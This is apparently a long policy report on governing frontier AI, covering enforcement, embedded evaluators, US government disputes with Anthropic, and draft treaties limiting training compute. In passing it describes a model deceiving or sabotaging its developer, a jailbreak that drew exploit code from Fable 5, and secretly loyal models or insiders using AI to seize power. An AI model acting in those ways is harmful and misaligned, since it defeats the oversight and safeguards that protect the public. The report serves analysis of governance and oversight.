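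To use this route, the FTC would have to show that the claim was misleading and that it mattered to customers, which is difficult when the claim is only that companies "should" do something. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop, and large civil penalties come only if the company breaks that order. The argument would be strongest against a false statement of fact, such as an announcement in February that an audit had taken place. Enforcement also depends on whether an administration that prefers the industry to police itself is willing to act. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, does not recommend relying on this route. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asks Congress to act.

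The accord says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act already contains many of the same principles, including independent evaluation. The six signatories would find it awkward to argue that such duties are unworkable, though they could still dispute the details.

### Early tests of binding law

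In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models. Signing is optional, but developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

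Meta broke no law by refusing to sign, but it still has to obey the Act. It must prove in some other way that it complies, and it can expect more questions from the Commission. It is still unclear how well any of these companies obeys the Act, because the Commission gained the power to fine them only in August 2026 and such investigations usually take years.

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The law had taken effect less than six weeks earlier. OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework required safeguards at that rating against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models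 that could also act by themselves over long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office told *Fortune* that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The complaint shows how the law can give outsiders a chance to detect a breach through disclosure alone. The Midas Project built its case by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published. But the dispute was over the meaning of a rule that OpenAI had written for itself. A company can avoid the next complaint about such a rule by rewording it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

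### Fines against revenue

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in enough to cover SB 53's $1 million fine in about ten and a half minutes and South Korea's maximum fine in thirteen seconds. The European Union's fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue.

Suppose that skipping a required test lets the developer release a new model one week early, and that the model adds 10% to its revenue. The week is then worth about $96 million. Even if detection were certain, California's fine could not deter the company unless the attorney general proved about 96 separate violations. The European fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the gain once that chance is above 6.4%.

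This comparison makes the European law look somewhat stronger than it is. The $1.5 billion is the maximum fine, and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate to the breach. Breaking California's SB 53 would also hurt a company beyond the fine, since a proven violation would frighten business customers and help anyone suing the company. Still, a company that cares little about its reputation has almost no financial reason to obey SB 53.

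### Evaluators inside the company

Most of what a regulator would want to detect happens inside AI companies, where embedded evaluators are meant to see it. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

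Anthropic's power over what METR publishes has varied between projects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement than the one that covered the embedded team. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving had different terms from both.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could remove |
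|---|---|---|
| Review of the risk report's misalignment section (October 2026) | The internal version of the report | Anything, with a veto over publication; it removed nothing |
| Assessment of the pace of progress (November 2026) | Internal data over 11 weeks, and about 15 staff interviews | Any non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |
| Embedded team (since October 2026) | Most systems open to the company's own risk assessors | Narrowly defined passages, with no veto; METR may object in public |

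The newest terms are better for the public, but Anthropic granted them voluntarily and still chooses its evaluators. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Paying for evaluation is another difficulty. METR relies on donations and accepts no fees from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Few organisations could do the same on a large scale. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Accenture, a consulting firm, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's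 programming tool. The arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria, under which an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Reaching the threshold is therefore expensive for Anthropic, which judges for itself whether it has done so. METR's work in 2026 gives the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn from inside a developer.

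The company said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, the company's best estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

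METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

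The August statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was probably not a lie. But Anthropic left out its doubt about the question that determined whether costly precautions were required. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic could probably rely on that exception.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then estimated how much the company's progress had sped up. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of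 the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The evidence is therefore stronger for some acceleration than for a doubling. METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic took a report of about 100 pages and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the danger. This is a serious argument, but the cuts also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider cannot tell which motive was behind a particular cut.

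Access seems to have improved the public's knowledge. An earlier review by METR (2026), published in May, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. But neither review obliged the company to do anything, and the second came late, reporting in November on models from mid-July. At twice the old pace, the months in between would have brought as much progress as more than seven months did before.

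One remedy is to let a public body read material that the public cannot see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi urges Congress to subpoena the full report. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act could see such evidence routinely, without a company's invitation.

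## What if the government itself works against the public interest?

Licences, audits, powers to block a model and government evaluators inside AI companies would protect the public only if the government used them for the public's benefit. Officials could instead use them to punish a critic or favour a friendly company, and a government can exempt its own agencies. Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026 tested how well American law guards against this.

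### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful use" without these limits, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred its contractors from using them in work for the department.

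The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But a promise to act lawfully protects people only as well as the law does. The government's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret that law, as they were with warrantless surveillance after 2001.

When Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, paused the ban in March, she pointed out that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else if it disliked Anthropic's terms. She called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for speech that the constitution protects (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). In August she ruled the designation unlawful, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*,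 2026).

But Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the challenge to the other one. The statute in Lin's case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in Washington concerns "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. National Law Review adds that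 the reasoning could even apply to a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labelling the company a danger, which suggested to her that it did not really fear sabotage. The appeals court noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety, and concluded that the break was over the contract, not anything the company had said. Both inferences are plausible, because a government could have a real grievance about a contract and still choose a penalty meant to hurt the company.

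For now the designation applies to defence work, but other agencies may still use Claude. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The appeals court observed that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. A smaller developer might not have survived losing its government customers.

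### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to selected organisations so they could defend software against hackers, and Fable 5 went to the general public. On 11 June Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. After several calls between officials and Amodei, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even a foreign employee in its own offices. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

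The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

The episode shows that the American government can stop a frontier developer from offering a model within about a day of hearing of a problem. But the order worked because Anthropic obeyed and because the model ran on servers that the company or its partners controlled. The government could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. The order also stopped only access to the model, not development. American staff could have kept training a successor, although Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that barring foreign employees might have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

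It is much less clear whether the government used this power well. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Sacks described the export order as a reluctant step. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning of a national-security threat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and complained that the letter gave no details of the concern.

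Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers used the technique to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testers consider its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

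Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but the government published no evidence against them, and they undermine its reason for treating Fable 5 differently from rival models. An official had told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. If weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the report was a poor reason to shut down only Anthropic's. Officials could not have known this on the first evening, so a pause of a few days was easier to defend than one of 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This weakens the theory that they singled out Anthropic in revenge, although only Anthropic received an order backed by penalties.

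The order also harmed people who had no say in it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it became unavailable. French politicians called for Europe to have AI that the US government could not shut off. An American regulator answers to American voters, so even a conscientious one may give little weight to losses abroad.

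### Was a chatbot's answer an export?

The government used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in breadth. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models that deliberately avoided licensing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

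Access to Fable is hard to treat as an export because nothing obvious left the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable users type questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. One regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered foreigners from every country.

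The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from finished software, and the rules still don't treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein thinks a more promising argument is that the model's answers are themselves controlled technology when they contain information needed to build or use a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.

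No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued the US government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). A future administration could therefore send the same letter to another company. A regime actor would find that useful, because the government needed no published standard, hearing or public explanation to send it.

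### Exemptions for the state

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation builds or uses them. The Act therefore does not cover a surveillance system that a private contractor builds solely for an intelligence service. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, the Act does apply if police later use the same system for ordinary law enforcement. Similarly, a developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public keeps its duties for that model even if an army also buys it.

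The exemption follows from the EU's founding treaties, which leave national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020, in cases about phone and internet data, that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Even so, people can challenge a secret system only if they know it exists.

The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights body with 46 members, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Under the treaty, a state "shall not be required to apply" the rules to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all, so that condition does not apply there. A citizen of a member state could still take a case about AI surveillance to the European Court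 of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights. But neither AI instrument requires anyone to test a military or intelligence model for loss of control or to report an accident with it.

Some secrecy is justified, because publishing how a defence system fails would help an enemy. But the blanket exemptions go further than secrecy requires. Governments could use inspectors with security clearances, much as some parliaments oversee their spy agencies through closed committees.

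### Rules that serve the ruling party

In China, a developer can obey the law and still fail to serve the public because of what the law itself requires. The 2023 measures on generative AI require developers to uphold "core socialist values", which rule out content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the country's image. In practice, the Communist Party decides what this means. The measures also include protections that people in any country might want, such as rules against discrimination and the misuse of personal data.

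A technical standard of February 2024 sets a test for the political duties. A developer must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. To pass, the model therefore has to discuss the approved subjects and give acceptable answers, rather than avoid politics altogether.

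This can hurt the model's users. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for warning colleagues about a new disease that turned out to be Covid-19. A chatbot that passed on such a warning today would help its users, but the authorities could treat the answer as a harmful rumour and suspend the service. A Chinese developer that obeys every rule may therefore have built a model that leaves out information its users need.

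Democratic governments have also tried to influence the output of language models. A July 2025 executive order directed US agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's idea of ideological neutrality. The order covers only government purchases, so a developer may sell a different model to everyone else.

### Coups without soldiers

A government that misuses AI rules can still lose an election. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a worse case, where a small group uses AI to seize power or to make itself impossible to remove. They argue that rulers depend on police officers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) also describes this check on the state. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If machines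 did the work of police officers, soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer need their consent.

A head of state could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone inside a developer could instead train a model to be secretly loyal. Such a model would behave like a spy, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. A few people could also keep the most capable model to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive and some trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually begin to use it for their own ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that hackers or insiders could take over an automated army that someone else built.

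The argument depends on AI replacing most of the people whose refusal would matter. Armies still consist mostly of humans, so an AI-run coup is not yet possible, though AI could already help a government watch its opponents. The danger also falls if several developers stay close in capability, because a coup's opponents would then have models about as good as the plotters'. The danger would grow if one company or state pulled far ahead, for instance by automating its AI research.

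Davidson and colleagues propose that governments act before anyone can attempt a coup using AI. The law would require developers to train models that refuse to help with a coup, and to have outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person could command enough military AI to seize power. Legislators and courts would have the expertise to oversee the leading projects, and governments would avoid concentrating development in one national project unless another danger left them no choice.

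The Pentagon dispute shows how hard the first of these safeguards would be to keep. A model that refuses to help with a coup must be able to refuse its own government, and the appeals court held that training a model to refuse official tasks can make its developer a supply-chain risk. Congress would have to say expressly that such refusals are lawful. Excluding Anthropic also leaves the Pentagon with fewer suppliers. Politicians have a selfish reason to accept these limits early, while neither party knows who will hold the presidency when machines can replace soldiers. A party that expects to stay in power no longer has that reason.

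### An insulated agency, courts or citizens

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models. The agency would have its own emergency powers, a range of remedies short of a shutdown, and safeguards against capture, and it would apply the same process to every developer. Critics could object that industry would capture the agency or the president would control it. Rasser replies that the present system is already worse, because in June one company's unchecked claim about another led to a worldwide shutdown.

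That answers the worry about industry better than the worry about presidents. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1914 statute allowed removal only for misconduct or neglect. Legal independence may not stop a president determined to ignore it. The three bills in Congress offer even less protection, because they would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons and prove a danger at a hearing might protect developers better than legal independence, because a court can enforce those duties even after the president has replaced the agency's leaders.

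Courts have already partly restrained the government. Lin's order against one of the two designations is now permanent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The main objection to relying on courts is that they are slow and tend to defer to the executive on security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. The court ruled on the case itself almost seven months after the designation, while the June order lasted only 18 days. A government can therefore do a lot of damage with short orders that it withdraws before a judge considers them.

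A third proposal would take part of the decision away from governments. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and states. Its members would be chosen by lottery to represent the population, and they would hear evidence and recommend a policy. The essay argues that companies and countries would prefer to slow down together but fear that the others will not. Each needs evidence from an observer they all trust that its rivals are keeping their word. Evaluators chosen by the companies and using the companies' own definitions of risk cannot reassure a rival government.

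The main objection to a citizens' assembly is that it cannot make anyone obey. In 2019 President Macron convened 150 French citizens to propose climate policies and promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. In a worldwide assembly, authoritarian governments could also choose or intimidate the members from their countries. Members would depend on experts for technical evidence, so whoever selected the experts would have a lot of influence. An assembly could still help settle how much risk people are willing to accept in exchange for faster progress, which neither officials nor developers have any special claim to decide.

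## What would an international agreement contain?

No international agreement in force limits how capable an AI model may become or how much compute a developer may use to train one. Governments have written one treaty on AI and human rights, opened several channels for talks and issued several appeals. The detailed plans for a binding limit come from researchers and campaigners, and the most detailed would ban training runs of a size that leading developers exceeded several years ago.

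### Treaties, talks and appeals

The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of these texts that can bind a state, though it has exemptions for security and defence. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. It binds only signatories that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including three members of the Council. Its main duties concern how public authorities use AI, and each state may choose how to deal with private companies. It does not limit training, so a frontier developer could keep building larger models in a state that fully complied.

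In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the panel of 40 scientists that reported on the July 2026 incident and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and campaigners meet. The panel advises without prescribing policy, and the dialogue cannot pass rules. Both deal only with non-military AI.

In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a Super Intelligence Dialogue alongside their new channel for reporting AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be one likely reason for a report. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. No US federal law requires this, and reports under California's and New York's laws go to state officials.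 The US government could therefore promise to warn China of an incident but not learn of it in time.

Presidents Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in China in November. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Without a text, neither side can show that the other has broken the promise, or even what it covers. An officer who spends five seconds approving a machine's list of targets might satisfy it. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

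President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has the most ambitious aim of the appeals, an international body to oversee AI development, but it only asks UN members to "explore" creating one. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call has 22 signatories from the European Commission and 20 countries, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). France has since published its own appeal, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which affirms a "common responsibility" for building safe AI.

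Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks politicians are overlooking the laws they already have. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He says prison terms for executives or fines in the billions, under European law and existing laws against hacking, would end the recklessness sooner. He is right about the speed, but European and American prosecutors have little power over a Chinese developer that sells nothing in their markets, and a national law cannot change that.

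### Two governments with a veto

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of 15 articles, with notes on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore need to prove only what the developer did with its chips.

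An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general appointed by the Council for four years. In an emergency, the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Other members of the agreement could suggest amendments but not vote on them, and would be bound by any that were adopted.

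Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as quick and realistic, since the two countries lead in AI and no agreement would work without them. But The Tribune fears a similar outcome from the present talks, with two powers setting rules for everyone else. The veto also protects the two states most able to cheat. Inspectors would need the Council's consent to visit a suspected site, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each of the two gather its own intelligence and act on what it finds.

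Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty led by Beijing. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for its nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

### Limits on training and chips

Article IV sorts training runs by size. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must first report its code, its data and the compute it expects to use. It may use only techniques on an approved list, and it must wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10^24, the treaty bans training, though the technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The limit for further training of an existing model is lower, at 10^23.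 By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and because anyone can download many of them, the treaty can only try to limit how much people improve them.

The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. 30,000 H100s, which need three months to perform 10^26 FLOP, would reach the ban's threshold in less than a day.

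A developer with enough hidden chips could ignore all this. Article V therefore gives members 120 days to move every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors can enter. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards, and the Council could cap how many the factories make.

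The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and run at half their capacity. Sixteen would then take about two years to reach the second training limit, 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to reach the first, 10^22 FLOP, so their owner could easily exceed the first unnoticed. Dividing a large cluster into small ones would not evade the rule, because chips count together if they share a building, a fast connection or a task.

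### Limits on research

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a level that takes 10^24 FLOP to reach now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could reach it in a week.

Article VIII restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread over many sites, and into faster chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach the parts that the technical body prohibits. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. This line would be hard to draw, because research on one application can also improve general-purpose AI. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, were working on machine translation.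 Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer brought a sevenfold saving in compute.

Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. Their main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. AI researchers would probably challenge a ban on these grounds within weeks. There are also more AI researchers than bomb designers. The draft's notes estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for a government to track, but millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

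### Treatment of non-members

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a developer in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to restrain countries that don't sign it.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to outsiders, and would need permission to sell outsiders even ordinary advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent computing power in members' data centres, under the same monitoring as everyone else. The main reward for joining is that a country could keep its large clusters and buy more chips. A country that stayed out and tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions and, as a last resort, attack.

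### Why the thresholds differ a thousandfold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four of them name a compute limit: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last column of the table shows how many H100s, each running at 40% of capacity, would reach the banned amount of compute in one year.

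| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring begins (FLOP) | Ban begins (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 | 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | 80,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | 80,000 |

The proposals differ partly because they would stop AI at different points. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from compute alone. Scher and colleagues therefore chose a limit slightly below the strong models of August 2025, although they did not consider those models dangerous. Miotti and Aguirre set their bans above the largest models of that year, so the leading developers could have continued under licence. *A Narrow Path* also depends less on its compute limit, because it would directly ban some dangerous abilities, such as improving other AIs.

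A low limit also leaves a margin for better algorithms. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, in a little over six years 10^24 FLOP would be enough to do what takes 10^27 today. A limit that must hold for decades therefore has to start low, fall regularly or come with a ban on research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues propose both a low starting limit and a research ban.

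In practice the gap is narrower than in the table. Miotti and colleagues would also cap processing speed at 10^19 FLOP per second, the full capacity of about 10,000 H100s. Working at 40% of that speed, a data centre would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and in one year it would get only slightly past 10^26. Over a year, their plan therefore allows about 100 times as much computation as Scher's. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a data centre could reach the ban's threshold in less than ten months.

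A low limit is much harder to police, because 80 chips fit in a room while 80,000 need an enormous building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, the search for hidden chips is the first part of an agreement to fail. Negotiators would have to give up either some of the safety margin or some of their confidence that nobody is cheating.

### When the limits would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight weapons and environmental treaties for guidance on when AI limits should end. None of the treaties specifies an achievement that would end it. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave.

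Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the compute limit by a step, from termination conditions, which end the agreement. The best condition would closely track the real danger and leave no doubt about whether the parties had met it. Simple conditions are easy to exploit. If the limits end on a fixed date, developers can spend the years before it preparing to race. If they end after a period without AI accidents, anyone who wants to keep the limits can stage an accident, and a government that wants to end them has a reason to hide one. If they end when a joint global AI project begins, any state whose participation the treaty requires can prolong the limits by staying out.

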